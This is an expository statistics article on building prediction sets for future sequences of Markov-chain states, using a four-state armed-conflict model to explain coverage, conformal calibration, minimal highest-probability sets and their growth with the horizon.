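# Prediction sets for future state sequences: construction, coverage guarantees, size and usefulness

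## What a prediction set for a future sequence is

Many processes move between a few distinct states. A country, for example, may go from peace to the outbreak of violence, then to war, and then to the end of violence. Forecasts of such a process often cover several future time steps, because the order and timing of the states matter as well as the final state. A prediction set for a future sequence is a list of possible sequences of states over those steps that contains the true sequence with at least a stated probability, such as 80% or 95%. It is roughly like a margin of error, but for a sequence instead of a number. Forecasters can derive such a set from a probability model of the process or use conformal prediction, a technique from statistics and machine learning that compares each candidate sequence with past data and keeps those that do not look unusual.

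To state the problem exactly, suppose that the process has m possible states and that an observer has recorded T successive steps of it. This record is the history. The next h steps, taken together as one object, form a trajectory, and h is the horizon. There are mʰ conceivable trajectories. The forecaster chooses a tolerable error rate α and needs a rule that turns a history into a set C of trajectories with

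P(true trajectory ∈ C) ≥ 1 − α.

The probability on the left is the rule's coverage, and 1 − α is the target coverage. The set of all mʰ trajectories trivially meets the requirement but is useless, so the difficulty is meeting it with few trajectories.

### A four-state example

In *Conflict Forecasting via Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes*, Basarkar, Kendall and colleagues (2026) forecast sequences of this kind for armed conflict. They test their methods on an artificial process with four monthly states, which is small enough to work through by hand. State 1, peace, is a month without deaths from fighting after another month without them. State 2, escalation, is a month with deaths after a month without them. State 3, war, is a month with deaths after another month with deaths. State 4, de-escalation, is a month without deaths after a month with them. They averaged the records of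 86 countries to get the probabilities of moving from one state to the next.

| From | to 1 (peace) | to 2 (escalation) | to 3 (war) | to 4 (de-escalation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (peace) | 0.895 | 0.105 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (escalation) | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 3 (war) | 0 | 0 | 0.722 | 0.278 |
| 4 (de-escalation) | 0.653 | 0.347 | 0 | 0 |

The table is the transition matrix of a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends on the past only through the current state. The zeros follow from the definitions of the states. For example, war cannot turn into peace without a month of de-escalation. Each state has two possible successors, so from a given start only 2⁶ = 64 of the 4⁶ = 4,096 conceivable six-month trajectories can occur. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the table entries for its transitions.

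### Point forecasts, distributions and sets

The simplest forecast names one trajectory. For a country at peace, the most probable trajectory is six more months of peace, with probability 0.895⁶ ≈ 0.51, so a forecaster who names it is wrong about half the time. For a country at war, the most probable trajectory is six more months of war, but its probability is only 0.722⁶ ≈ 0.14. A trajectory in which violence stops next month and peace holds for the remaining five is almost as probable, at 0.12, and would call for entirely different plans. A forecast that says only "six months of war" omits both probabilities.

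A forecaster might instead name the most likely state for each month separately. If the chain starts in war, state 3 is the most likely in months one, two and three, with probabilities 0.722, 0.521 and 0.425. In month four, peace (state 1) becomes more likely than state 3, with probability 0.389 against 0.351, and it remains the most likely state in months five and six. The forecast is therefore 3, 3, 3, 1, 1, 1. This sequence has probability zero because the chain never moves directly from state 3 to state 1.

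*A generalized risk approach to path inference based on hidden Markov models* (Lember and Koloydenko, 2010) analyses both methods for processes whose states are observed only through noisy signals. The single most probable path suits a user who counts one wrong step as complete failure. Choosing the most probable state at each step maximises the expected number of correct steps. In the conflict chain, the path chosen this way gets 3.0 of the six months right on average, against 2.6 for six months of war, but it can never be right in all six. Restricting the search to possible paths gives 3, 3, 3, 4, 1, 1 instead, which gets 2.8 months right on average and occurs with probability 0.06. In Lember and Koloydenko's experiments, step-by-step methods restricted to possible paths could still return paths of very low probability. The most probable path is not typical of what happens either. In their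 example, the most probable sequence of tosses of a biased coin shows the favoured side every time, which is unlikely to happen in a long sequence.

So a point forecast depends on what the user counts as an error. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) argues that a request for a point forecast makes sense only if it states the scoring rule or names a feature of the forecaster's distribution, such as its mean. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) goes further and reserves the word "forecast" for the full predictive distribution, treating any single value as a decision based on the losses from error.

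In the conflict chain, the full distribution is a list of 64 trajectories with their probabilities. A user can compute from it the answer to any question about the coming half-year, such as the chance that violence returns after a lull. A separate distribution for each month would not be enough, because such a question depends on how the months are related. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025), an analysis of pretrained time-series models, makes this point about the forms their output can take. Samples of whole future paths directly support questions about when a series first crosses a threshold or how long it stays there, whereas quantiles for each step need an additional model of the dependence between steps. The weakness of a full distribution is that every number in it comes from the model. If the forecaster has estimated the transition matrix badly, or if the process is not a Markov chain,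 the 64 probabilities are wrong and a user cannot detect the error from the list.

A prediction set holds less information than a probability distribution over trajectories. It gives the user some trajectories and one number, the coverage, but doesn't rank the trajectories or give a probability for any particular event. The set is useful mainly for what it excludes. Suppose a user plans for war to be over by the final month whenever no trajectory in an 80% set ends in war. War in the final month will then upset these plans in at most 20% of all forecasts. This guarantee can hold even when the model is bad, unlike a probability taken directly from the model. Basarkar and colleagues give that as a reason for using sets in their field, where a wrong prediction has serious consequences and the process is hard to model correctly.

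### Coverage at each step and coverage of the whole trajectory

A prediction set contains the true trajectory only if it is right at every step. This joint coverage is a stricter requirement than coverage at each step separately. For example, a forecaster might give a 90% set of states for each of six months. If the misses never occur together, their probabilities add up to 60%, so the six sets guarantee only 40% coverage of the trajectory. Joint coverage is 0.9⁶ ≈ 53% if the misses are independent, and 90% if they always coincide. For h steps, each with miss probability α, *Joint Prediction Regions for time-series models* (2024) gives the general range as max(0, 1 − hα) to 1 − α.

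In the conflict chain, starting from war, the smallest set of states with at least 90% probability is {3, 4} in month one and {1, 3, 4} in each of months two to six. The sets leave out escalation from month two onwards, when its monthly probability is between 8.8% and 9.9%. A trajectory stays inside all six sets exactly when it avoids escalation for six months, which has a probability of 59%. The monthly sets also describe the future imprecisely, because they allow 2 × 3⁵ = 486 combinations of states, of which only seven can occur.

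The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the error rate α equally among the h steps and gives each one a set at level 1 − α/h. *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) applies it to keep an entire trajectory within bounds. The correction requires no assumption about how the steps depend on one another, as *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022) notes, but it can make the sets much larger than necessary. For 90% joint coverage over six months, each monthly set has to reach 98.3%. When the starting state is war, escalation then returns to every set from month two onwards, and the combined forecast includes all 64 possible trajectories, so it is certain to be right but uninformative.

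One can avoid this by judging each trajectory as a whole. *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (He and Yang, 2026) does this for numerical series. It combines the forecast errors at all horizons into one score and compares that score with one threshold. It measures each squared error relative to the recent average squared error at the same horizon, so that the noisier, more distant steps do not dominate the score. For state sequences, the obvious counterpart is to rank whole trajectories by their probability, which immediately rules out impossible ones.

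### Marginal and conditional coverage

A coverage of 80% is an average, and its meaning depends on what it averages over. Marginal coverage averages over all possible histories, starting states and futures. Conditional coverage holds some circumstance fixed. He and Yang define both for whole trajectories. Marginal coverage requires the set to contain the next h values with probability 1 − α overall, while conditional coverage requires the same probability at essentially every value of the new covariates, the explanatory variables that the forecaster observes for the first step to be forecast.

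Average coverage can differ greatly from coverage given the current state. For one-month forecasts that name only the most likely next state, Basarkar and colleagues calculate coverage from the transition matrix: 0.895 from peace, 0.722 from war, 0.653 from de-escalation and 0.5 from escalation. In the long run the chain spends 62% of months at peace, 18% at war and 10% in each of the other two states, so the weighted average is 0.80. A forecaster could truthfully call these 80% sets, but for a country that has just had its first month of violence, the set would be right only half the time. The average is higher because it includes long stretches of peace, which are easy to forecast.

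When the circumstance takes only a few values, one can group the cases by value and set a separate threshold for each group. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) proves that this gives the target coverage within each group, under the assumption conformal prediction already needs. However, each threshold is then based on less data.

Coverage can also be assessed with the history held fixed. The 95% is a property of the procedure, and it may not hold for a particular set once the history is known. Shafer and Vovk (2008), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, explain this in terms of betting. Before anyone has seen the data, a 95% rule justifies offering odds of 19 to 1 that its set will contain the truth. Once the forecaster has seen the data and the resulting set, it may be wise to withdraw the offer. A conformal set can even be empty,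 and is then certain to be wrong. Such sets are consistent with 95% coverage as long as all misses, including the empty sets, make up no more than 5% of cases.

### Exchangeability and the rank argument

Conformal prediction achieves marginal coverage without a correct model of the process. In its basic form it assumes only that the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the same values has the same joint probability. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a bag, even though each draw changes the odds for the next.

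Shafer and Vovk illustrate the reasoning with 19 numbers that students of Emanuel Czuber produced in 1900 by drawing balls from an urn. Sorted by size, they are:

10, 12, 12, 13, 14, 15, 15, 17, 17, 17, 17, 17, 18, 18, 19, 19, 20, 22, 22.

To build a 95% prediction set for the twentieth number from the first nineteen, we test each candidate value by adding it to the list and computing the average of all twenty. We then measure each value's distance from that average. This distance is the nonconformity score, which is higher for more unusual values. We discard a candidate only if its score is higher than all the others. If the candidate is the true twentieth number, all twenty values are exchangeable and each has the same chance of lying farthest from the average, so we discard the true value with probability at most 1 in 20. The remaining candidates therefore include it with probability at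 least 95%.

If the candidate is 24, the average becomes 16.9. The candidate is then 7.1 from the average, while the most distant of the old numbers, 10, is 6.9 away, so the set excludes 24. If the candidate is 23, the average is 16.85 and the candidate is 6.15 away, closer than the 10 at 6.85, so the set includes 23. The same check at the lower end includes 10 and excludes 9. The 95% set is therefore every whole number from 10 to 23, and it contains the actual twentieth number, 16. R. A. Fisher's classical formula, which assumes a normal distribution, gives the same set.

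The general rule works for both labels and numbers. Let n be the number of values including the candidate. Each value gets a score that compares it with the others without regard to their order. Let p be the fraction of the n scores at least as large as the candidate's. The rule keeps the candidate if p exceeds α. If p is computed the same way for each of the n values, at most αn of them can have a p of α or less. The true value is equally likely to hold any position in the ranking, so the rule discards it with probability at most α. Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that this proof uses only the scores computed with the true value in place. Scores for false candidates affect the size of the set but not its coverage.

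When the outcome is a label, a prediction set can contain every possible label or none. Shafer and Vovk predict the species of an iris, *setosa* or *versicolor*, from the length of its sepal and a sample of 24 other plants. The new plant's sepal measures 6.8, longer than any in the sample. The score is the distance to the nearest plant of the same species divided by the distance to the nearest plant of the other. If the plant is *setosa*, its score is 1.3/0.1 = 13. Two of the 25 scores, counting its own, are at least that large, so p is 2/25 = 0.08. If it is *versicolor*, its score is 0.1/1.3 ≈ 0.077, eight scores are at least that large, and p is 8/25 = 0.32. The 95% set therefore contains both species and doesn't narrow the prediction. The 92% set contains only *versicolor*, which is correct. At a confidence of two thirds the set is empty, which suggests that the plant is unusual for either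 species.

Any score of this kind gives valid coverage, but a poor one gives large sets. Shafer and Vovk repeated the iris exercise on 1,000 random samples at the 92% level. Sets from the nearest-neighbour score contained the right species 959 times, but 795 of them listed both species. Sets from a score based on distance from the species average contained the right species 918 times, almost exactly the 92% target, and only 477 of them listed both.

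The months of a conflict history do not satisfy the assumption, because their possible orders are not all equally likely. In the four-state chain, the order escalation, war, de-escalation is possible, but the reverse order has probability zero because de-escalation never leads straight to war. The rank argument therefore does not apply to single months and requires larger units that can be reordered. Basarkar and colleagues describe two ways to find them. One treats entire sequences from many independent cases as the units, and the other cuts one long sequence into blocks that can be swapped without changing the number of transitions of each kind.

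## Theory: the smallest possible set when the process is known

Conformal prediction works without a correct model of the process. To judge how much larger this makes its sets, it helps to know how small a set could be if the forecaster had the correct model. If the process is a Markov chain and the forecaster knows its transition matrix P, the forecaster can directly calculate the smallest set that any method could produce while keeping the same coverage from every current state.

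### The highest-probability set

To build the highest-probability set, the forecaster calculates each trajectory's probability as the product of its transition probabilities, sorts the trajectories from most to least probable and takes them in that order until their total probability reaches 1 − α. For a country at war in the four-state conflict chain, only eight three-month trajectories are possible:

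| Rank | Trajectory | Calculation | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 3, 3 | 0.722 × 0.722 × 0.722 | 0.376 | 0.376 |
| 2 | 4, 1, 1 | 0.278 × 0.653 × 0.895 | 0.162 | 0.539 |
| 3 | 3, 3, 4 | 0.722 × 0.722 × 0.278 | 0.145 | 0.684 |
| 4 | 3, 4, 1 | 0.722 × 0.278 × 0.653 | 0.131 | 0.815 |
| 5 | 3, 4, 2 | 0.722 × 0.278 × 0.347 | 0.070 | 0.884 |
| 6 | 4, 2, 3 | 0.278 × 0.347 × 0.500 | 0.048 | 0.933 |
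| 7 | 4, 2, 4 | 0.278 × 0.347 × 0.500 | 0.048 | 0.981 |
| 8 | 4, 1, 2 | 0.278 × 0.653 × 0.105 | 0.019 | 1.000 |

The 80% set consists of the first four trajectories. It leaves out the four that pass through state 2, so it amounts to a forecast that violence, once it stops, will not break out again within the three months.

No set with fewer trajectories than the highest-probability set H can reach a total probability of 1 − α. Suppose a set A has m trajectories, where m is less than the number in H. Because H contains the most probable trajectories, A's total probability is at most that of the m most probable members of H. Those m members exclude at least the least probable member of H, and H without that member falls short of 1 − α, since otherwise the forecaster would have stopped adding trajectories earlier. A therefore falls short too. O'Neill (2022), in *Smallest covering regions and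 highest density regions for discrete distributions*, proves this for any discrete distribution, including those with infinitely many outcomes.

The smallest set need not be unique. At a target of 90%, the war example requires six trajectories, and four different sets of six reach the target. Two of them have a total probability of 0.933 and differ only in whether they include 4, 2, 3 or the equally probable 4, 2, 4. The other two have totals of 0.911 and 0.904. O'Neill calls a set canonical if it has the highest coverage among all sets of the minimal size, and sorting by probability always produces a canonical set. Basarkar and colleagues choose between equally probable trajectories at random.

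Because the forecaster builds a separate set for each current state, the coverage holds for each state and not only on average. For a three-month horizon and 80% coverage, the set contains two sequences from peace (total probability 0.801), five from escalation (0.831), four from war (0.815) and four from de-escalation (0.823). The set grows when the future is harder to predict, so its size is informative.

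### Overshoot and the randomised boundary

All four of those totals are above 0.80. Each trajectory must be included whole or left out, so the running total usually exceeds the target. The overshoot is always smaller than the probability of the last trajectory added, so it can be large when a few trajectories hold most of the probability. For one month ahead from peace, a 50% set must contain state 1 and so covers 89.5%. From war, the overshoot at 80% is 1.5 percentage points over three months but only 0.5 over six, because single trajectories become less probable as the horizon grows. Simulations by Basarkar and colleagues show the same overshoot, mainly at short horizons and low targets.

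A forecaster can remove the excess by leaving the last trajectory to chance. Let S be the running total before that trajectory and q its probability. The forecaster includes it with probability

r = (1 − α − S) / q

and otherwise leaves it out. The average coverage is then S + rq, which is exactly 1 − α. In the war example r is (0.80 − 0.684)/0.131, or about 0.89. The forecaster would issue the set of four 89% of the time and the set of three, which covers only 68.4%, the rest of the time.

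Basarkar and colleagues describe this rule but decide against using it, because a user who receives a particular set can no longer rely on it to hold 1 − α of the probability. They illustrate how little exact average coverage means by itself with a rule that returns the set of all possible trajectories with probability 1 − α and the empty set otherwise. Its average coverage is also exactly 1 − α, but it gives no information about the future.

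For the war example at 80%, the all-or-nothing rule returns 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 trajectories on average, while the randomised boundary rule returns 3.9. The boundary rule also adds or drops only one trajectory, so its sets are usually close to what the user expects. The objection is serious when that one trajectory carries most of the probability. For the 50% forecast from peace, r is 0.5/0.895 ≈ 0.56, so the forecaster would return an empty set 44% of the time. Few users would accept that in exchange for exact average coverage, and a set that covers somewhat too much seems the better choice.

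### Set prediction as data compression

The same sorted list solves a problem in information theory. Suppose someone wants to store a sequence in a fixed number of bits, k, and will tolerate failure with probability α. Kontoyiannis and Verdú (2012) explain in *Lossless Data Compression at Finite Blocklengths* that the best scheme gives each of the 2ᵏ − 1 most probable sequences its own k-bit string and uses the one remaining string to signal failure for all the others. The scheme fails exactly when the true sequence lies outside a highest-probability set. In the war example, it can store the three most probable trajectories with two bits and fails 31.6% of the time. With three bits, it can store seven and fails 1.9% of the time. Apart from rounding, the number of bits required is the logarithm of the minimal set size, so limits on compression are also limits on the size of prediction sets.

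In forecasting, the current state is already known, so it acts as side information. *Fundamental Limits of Lossless Data Compression with Side Information* (Gavalakis and Kontoyiannis, 2021) studies compression when both sender and receiver hold such related data, for example a reference genome or an earlier version of a file. The best code again sorts the sequences by probability, now conditional on the side information. The paper sets one limit on failure for a fixed piece of side information and another for the average over all side information, which parallels the difference between conditional and marginal coverage.

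### How fast the set grows

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Shannon found the size of the smallest set to first order. This set contains the most probable sequences of length h, added in decreasing order of probability until their total probability reaches a fixed level strictly between 0 and 1. As h grows, the logarithm of the number of sequences in the set, divided by h, approaches the entropy rate H. The limit is the same whether the level is 50% or 95%.

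The entropy rate is the average uncertainty, in bits, that each further step adds. For a Markov chain, it is the average entropy of the rows of the transition matrix, weighted by the long-run share of time spent in each state. A row with probabilities p has entropy −Σ p log₂ p. In the conflict chain, the row entropies are 0.485 bits for peace, 1 for escalation, 0.853 for war and 0.931 for de-escalation, and their weighted average is 0.647 bits per month. If both successors of every state were equally probable, the entropy rate would be one bit per month, and the set would have to grow almost as fast as the number of possible trajectories, 2ʰ.

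Kontoyiannis and Verdú add the second-order term. Let K be the size of the smallest set with coverage 1 − α. For long horizons,

log₂ K ≈ hH + σ√h · Q⁻¹(α).

Here σ² is the varentropy rate, which is the variance of surprise across trajectories, divided by h, in the limit of long horizons. The surprise of a trajectory is −log₂ of its probability. Q⁻¹(α) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α, which is 0.84 for an 80% set and 1.64 for a 95% set.

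The formula follows from summing the surprise over the steps of a trajectory. Each step contributes −log₂ of its transition probability, so the total over h steps is about hH on average, and by a central limit theorem it is approximately normal with standard deviation σ√h. To cover 1 − α of the probability, the set has to include trajectories with surprise up to the 1 − α quantile, which is approximately hH + σ√h · Q⁻¹(α). At most 2ᵇ trajectories can have a surprise of b bits or less, because each has a probability of at least 2⁻ᵇ and the probabilities cannot sum to more than one. Setting b to this quantile therefore gives 2ᵇ as an upper bound on K.

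The theorem assumes that every state can eventually reach every other, that the chain does not run in fixed cycles, that α is below one half, and that σ is positive. The chain need not start from its long-run distribution. Under these conditions, for large enough h, log₂ K exceeds the formula by at most a constant and falls below it by at most ½ log₂ h plus a constant.

For the conflict chain, σ² is 1.42 and σ is 1.19. Kontoyiannis and Verdú warn that averaging the variances within the rows does not in general give σ², and here that average is only 0.64. Surprises come in clusters because an outbreak of violence after peace is surprising in itself and also leads to states whose next steps are harder to predict. At 80% coverage, σ · Q⁻¹(0.2) is almost exactly 1, so the formula becomes roughly 0.65h + √h bits.

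| Months ahead | Possible trajectories (2ʰ) | Entropy term only | Both terms | Both terms, less ½ log₂ h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 15 | 81 | 33 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 220 | 2,400 | 700 |
| 36 | 69 billion | 10 million | 660 million | 110 million |

The entropy term alone gives the simplest estimate, but it leaves out a factor of about 65 at 36 months. The last two columns correspond to the theorem's upper and lower bounds with the unknown constants set to zero. Basarkar and colleagues note that conflict forecasters often forecast 12 or 36 months ahead. At 36 months, even a forecaster who knew this chain perfectly would need many millions of trajectories in an 80% set. That set would exclude nearly all of the 69 billion possible trajectories but would still be too large for anyone to read. Raising the coverage target enlarges the set by a larger factor at longer horizons. Going from 80%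 to 95% multiplies the 36-month estimate by about 50.

The approximation is poor at six months, where both terms together give 81 trajectories although only 64 exist. Direct calculation gives minimal 80% sets of 11 trajectories from peace, 22 from escalation, 19 from war and 18 from de-escalation. The average is 14, weighted by how often the chain is in each state. The entropy term alone gives 15, which is close only because the effects it omits happen to offset each other. A normal curve is a poor fit for six steps, particularly from peace, where one trajectory has 51% of the probability. The formula also ignores the current state, whose effect is small relative to the total over a long horizon but not over a short one.

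The unknown constants also matter because they are in the exponent, so an error of three bits changes the set size by a factor of eight. For independent draws, Kontoyiannis and Verdú give explicit constants. For Markov chains, their proof relies on an error bound for the central limit theorem that contains an unspecified constant. An explicit version of this bound exists for reversible chains, which look the same when run backwards, but it includes a factor of 13,000, and Kontoyiannis and Verdú consider it too loose to be useful. It also doesn't apply to the conflict chain, which is not reversible because war can turn into de-escalation but not the reverse.

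Kontoyiannis and Verdú check the approximation, including its logarithmic term, at a 10% failure rate on a simpler process, independent tosses of a coin that shows one side 11% of the time. Beyond 60 tosses, the approximate number of bits per toss is never more than 4% off. This is accurate enough for designing a compressor, but less so for counting the sequences in a prediction set. At 60 tosses the total is about 36 bits, and a 4% error in that total changes the number of sequences by a factor of 2.7.

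### Finding the set without listing every trajectory

Sorting every possible trajectory is easy when there are 64 but impractical when there are 69 billion. When the minimal set contains only a small fraction of them, a search can produce its members in order of probability without visiting the rest.

The Viterbi algorithm finds the single most probable path. It goes through the steps in order and keeps, for each state, only the best path that ends there. A list Viterbi algorithm finds the k most probable paths. The simplest version keeps the best k paths into every state at every step. In *Decoding HMMs using the k best paths*, Brown and Golod (2010) report that this takes k times as long as the ordinary algorithm and needs memory proportional to k × m × h. They reduce the memory by discarding partial paths as soon as no surviving path uses them. In their test, a 188-state model predicted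 which parts of 45 proteins cross the cell membrane. With k = 400, memory fell from 1,130 to 21 megabytes, while the running time rose from 317 to 553 seconds.

To build a prediction set with this version, the forecaster must choose k in advance without knowing how many trajectories are needed to reach 1 − α. Menon, Chen and colleagues (2017) face a similar problem in *Revisiting revisits in trajectory recommendation*, where they look for the best tourist route that never visits a place twice but cannot tell how far down the ranking it is. Serial list algorithms avoid the problem by producing paths one at a time. Nilsson and Goldberger (2001) show in *Sequentially Finding the N-Best List in Hidden Markov Models* that a single forward and backward pass over the steps provides all the information needed to extend the list as far as necessary.

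To find the three-month set from war, the search first makes a backward pass that records the most probable way to finish from each state at each step. The most probable trajectory is 3, 3, 3. The search groups all the others by whether they first leave it in month one, two or three. The most probable members of these groups are 4, 1, 1 (0.162) for month one, 3, 4, 1 (0.131) for month two and 3, 3, 4 (0.145) for month three. The search outputs 4, 1, 1 and splits the rest of its group in the same way, which adds 4, 2, 3 (0.048) and 4, 1, 2 (0.019) to the waiting candidates. It then outputs 3, 3, 4 and 3, 4, 1, which brings the running total to 0.815, and stops. No member of a group is more probable than its best member, so when the best member ranks too low, the search never has to examine the others.

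Menon and colleagues show that two well-known serial algorithms, one from signal processing and one from artificial intelligence, do essentially the same calculation, although one fixes the beginning of each candidate trajectory and the other fixes the end. In the notation used here, the time to find K trajectories grows in proportion to hm² + hmK + hK log(hK), so it depends on the size of the set rather than on the number of conceivable trajectories, mʰ.

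O'Neill gives a stopping rule that works even when trajectories arrive in no particular order. The forecaster keeps the smallest sufficient set of trajectories seen so far and stops once the total probability of all unseen trajectories is no greater than the probability of the set's least probable member. If the forecaster in the war example has seen the trajectories ranked one to five, the three unseen trajectories have a combined probability of 0.116. This is less than the 0.131 probability of the trajectory 3, 4, 1, so none of them can replace it in the set.

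Writing out K trajectories takes at least K steps, so no search can avoid the growth law. But a forecaster can instead store the set as a rule that includes every trajectory whose probability is above a threshold, with some convention for those exactly at it. Checking whether a given trajectory belongs to the set then takes h multiplications, even if the set has hundreds of millions of members. To estimate the threshold, the forecaster can simulate many trajectories from the chain, calculate the probability of each, and take the α-quantile of those probabilities.

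A list of fixed length is easier to produce but has no stated coverage. Brown and Golod also looked for exactly correct labellings of 247 membrane proteins. The most probable path was exactly correct for 2 proteins, and the 1,000 most probable paths included an exactly correct labelling for 46 (19%).

### When the transition matrix is an estimate

Forecasters have to estimate P from the history. They usually estimate the probability of moving from state i to state j by dividing the number of observed moves from i to j by the number of observed moves out of i. Basarkar and colleagues build their likelihood-based sets by substituting these estimates for the true probabilities. The resulting set is the smallest one that reaches 1 − α under the estimated chain, but it is not guaranteed to reach 1 − α under the true chain.

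Ordinary sampling error can make the set too small. A history of 200 months from the conflict chain contains about 36 months of war, so the estimated probability that war continues has a standard error of about 0.075. If the estimate is 0.85 instead of the true 0.722, an error of 1.7 standard errors, and all other entries are correct, the three-month trajectories (3, 3, 3), (3, 3, 4) and (4, 1, 1) appear to have a total probability of 0.81, and the forecaster stops at three. Their true total is 0.68. Errors also build up over longer horizons. The same history has about 124 months of peace, and estimates of the monthly chance of an outbreak will mostly lie between 0.05 and 0.16. These estimates imply a probability of six peaceful months between 0.74 and 0.35, while the true value is 0.51.

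A transition that never occurs in the history causes a different error, because its estimated probability is zero. Suppose a history contains only three months of de-escalation. All three are followed by peace with probability 0.653³, or 28%, and the estimated chain then rules out a return to violence immediately after a single calm month. Starting from war, 29% of six-month trajectories contain such a return. Even a set with a nominal coverage of 100% leaves these out, because their estimated probability is zero, so it would contain the truth at most 71% of the time. If the history contains only one state, the set contains one trajectory at every target.

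O'Neill advises against using raw frequencies, because sets based on them are volatile in small and moderate samples, and recommends estimates that smooth the probabilities and give some weight to outcomes not yet seen. The oldest such estimate is Laplace's rule of succession, which Basarkar and colleagues mention. After n successes in n trials, it puts the probability of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2), whereas the raw frequency is 1. With three calm months all followed by peace, the rule gives 4/5 for peace and 1/5 for a return to violence. The latter is still below the true 0.347, but it gives the missing trajectories a nonzero probability.

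The smoothing should apply only to transitions that the state definitions allow. If the forecaster added one imaginary observation for each of the four states, 2/7 of the probability in the de-escalation row would go to moves that cannot happen. Even with sensible smoothing, coverage depends on the estimated chain being close to the true one, and the prior assumption behind the smoothing can be wrong.

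Another way to avoid zeros is to append each candidate trajectory to the history before estimating P, so that every transition in the candidate has occurred at least once. Basarkar and colleagues explain that this fails for a highest-probability set because each candidate would have its own estimated chain. The candidates' probabilities would generally not add up to one, so a set whose probabilities total 80% would not hold 80% of any distribution.

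## Theory: guarantees from many independent sequences

A highest-probability set based on an estimated transition matrix can miss its target coverage without any sign of a problem. A forecaster can correct for this with records of many comparable cases, such as patients, machines or customers, where each record contains a history and the h steps that followed it. If the cases are independent and come from the same population, the records are exchangeable, even though the steps within a record usually depend on one another. The rank argument then applies to whole sequences instead of single values.

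### Calibrating whole trajectories

The standard method is split conformal prediction. The forecaster divides the records into training data and n calibration records, and fits a model, such as a transition matrix, to the training data. The model then stays fixed, whereas in the urn example each new candidate changed the average and all the scores.

A natural nonconformity score for a trajectory is minus the logarithm of its probability under the model, so that improbable trajectories score high. The forecaster calculates this score for what actually happened in each calibration record and sorts the n scores. The threshold q is the kth smallest, where

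k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. For a new history, the set contains every trajectory that scores at most q, or equivalently every trajectory with a model probability of at least τ = exp(−q).

With 99 calibration records and α = 0.1, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90. The model was fitted without these records or the new case, so the 99 calibration scores and the score of the new case's true trajectory are exchangeable. If no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks. It is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score exactly when its rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90%. Ties can only raise this probability. If k is larger than the number of calibration records, n, the threshold does not exist and the set must contain every possible trajectory. A 90% set therefore needs at least 9 calibration records to exclude any trajectories,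 and a 95% set needs at least 19.

Suppose 99 records follow the four-state conflict chain, the model has the correct transition matrix, and the horizon is three months. A likely value for the 90th smallest score is 3.06, which makes τ about 0.047. From war, the set contains seven of the eight possible trajectories, all except 4, 1, 2. From peace, it contains four trajectories with a total probability of 0.895. The total is 0.966 from escalation and 0.931 from de-escalation, and the weighted average across all four states is 0.92. The average exceeds 0.90 because two trajectories from peace, 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 4, have the same score and enter the set together. Without them it would be 0.86. The guarantee is marginal, so coverage for countries at peace can fall slightly below the target unless each current state has its own threshold.

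Calibration also corrects the earlier error, in which a forecaster overestimated the probability that war continues as 0.85. The three trajectories that appeared to form an 80% prediction set starting from war had a true probability of only 68%. With many calibration records that start in war, about 32% of the scores would lie above the cutoff for those three trajectories. The calibrated threshold would therefore rise to include a fourth trajectory, (3, 4, 1), which would bring coverage to 81.5%. The wrong model happens to select the same four trajectories as the correct one, but a model that ranked trajectories badly would need a larger set.

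Calibration lets the forecaster see when the model assigns zero probability to something that happens often. In the earlier example, the estimated chain gave zero probability to a return to violence after one calm month, although 29% of six-month trajectories from war include such a return. These trajectories have infinite scores. At an 80% target and with enough calibration records, the threshold is infinite too, so the set contains every conceivable trajectory and is useless.

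### Listing the set exactly

At most 1/τ trajectories can have a model probability of τ or more, by the same counting argument as in the growth formula. With τ = 0.047, the set has at most 21 members, regardless of the horizon or the number of states.

The threshold also makes the set easy to list. The first few steps of a trajectory, its prefix, are at least as probable as any continuation, because each further step multiplies the probability by a number no greater than one. A search can therefore extend prefixes one step at a time and drop those that fall below τ without missing any member of the set. For six months from peace with τ = 0.01, the prefix 2, 3, 4, 2 has a probability of 0.005, so the search drops it along with its four possible continuations. At most 1/τ prefixes remain at any length, so the search calculates at most hm/τ probabilities. It works for any model that gives probabilities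 for the next step. Some methods for beam search and robot planning instead calibrate each step of the search separately.

The bound can be large. For the conflict chain at 36 months and 80% coverage, the growth formula gives τ as about one in 660 million.

### Joint coverage from separate steps

Much of the research on collections of series concerns numerical forecasts. The methods usually build one interval or region for each of the h steps and must then ensure that, with the desired probability, all h contain the true values simultaneously.

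The simplest approach is the Bonferroni correction, which splits α equally over the steps. Stankevičiūtė, Alaa and van der Schaar (2021), in *Conformal Time-Series Forecasting*, apply it to a neural network that predicts all h values at once. At each step, the score is the absolute error and the threshold is the calibration error with rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α/h)⌉. They tested this by predicting recordings of brain activity ten steps ahead, with a 90% coverage target. The intervals contained the whole trajectory 96.5% of the time. Without the split, they contained it 59.4% of the time, although coverage at each step was 86% to 92%.

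Splitting α requires at least h/α − 1 calibration records. For six steps at 90% coverage this is 59, and even with 99 records every threshold is the largest calibration error at its step. Stankevičiūtė and colleagues forecast COVID-19 cases over 50 days with 100 calibration series, but the formula requires 499. With 100, each threshold would be the 101st smallest of 100 errors, which does not exist. The finite intervals they report covered 89.7% of trajectories but therefore have no formal guarantee.

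The method also makes intervals wider than necessary when errors at different steps tend to occur together. Wang and Politis (2021), in *Model-free Bootstrap Prediction Regions for Multivariate Time Series*, note that its coverage can be far above the target in this case. An alternative is to score each calibration record by its largest error at any step. If the new trajectory's largest error is below the threshold, all its other errors are too, so the ordinary rank argument gives joint coverage without dividing α. Nine records are again enough for a 90% guarantee. However, distant steps usually have the largest errors, so a single threshold makes the intervals for early steps too wide. Scaling the errors by step, as He and Yang do, avoids this, and the guarantee still holds if the forecaster estimates the scales from separate data.

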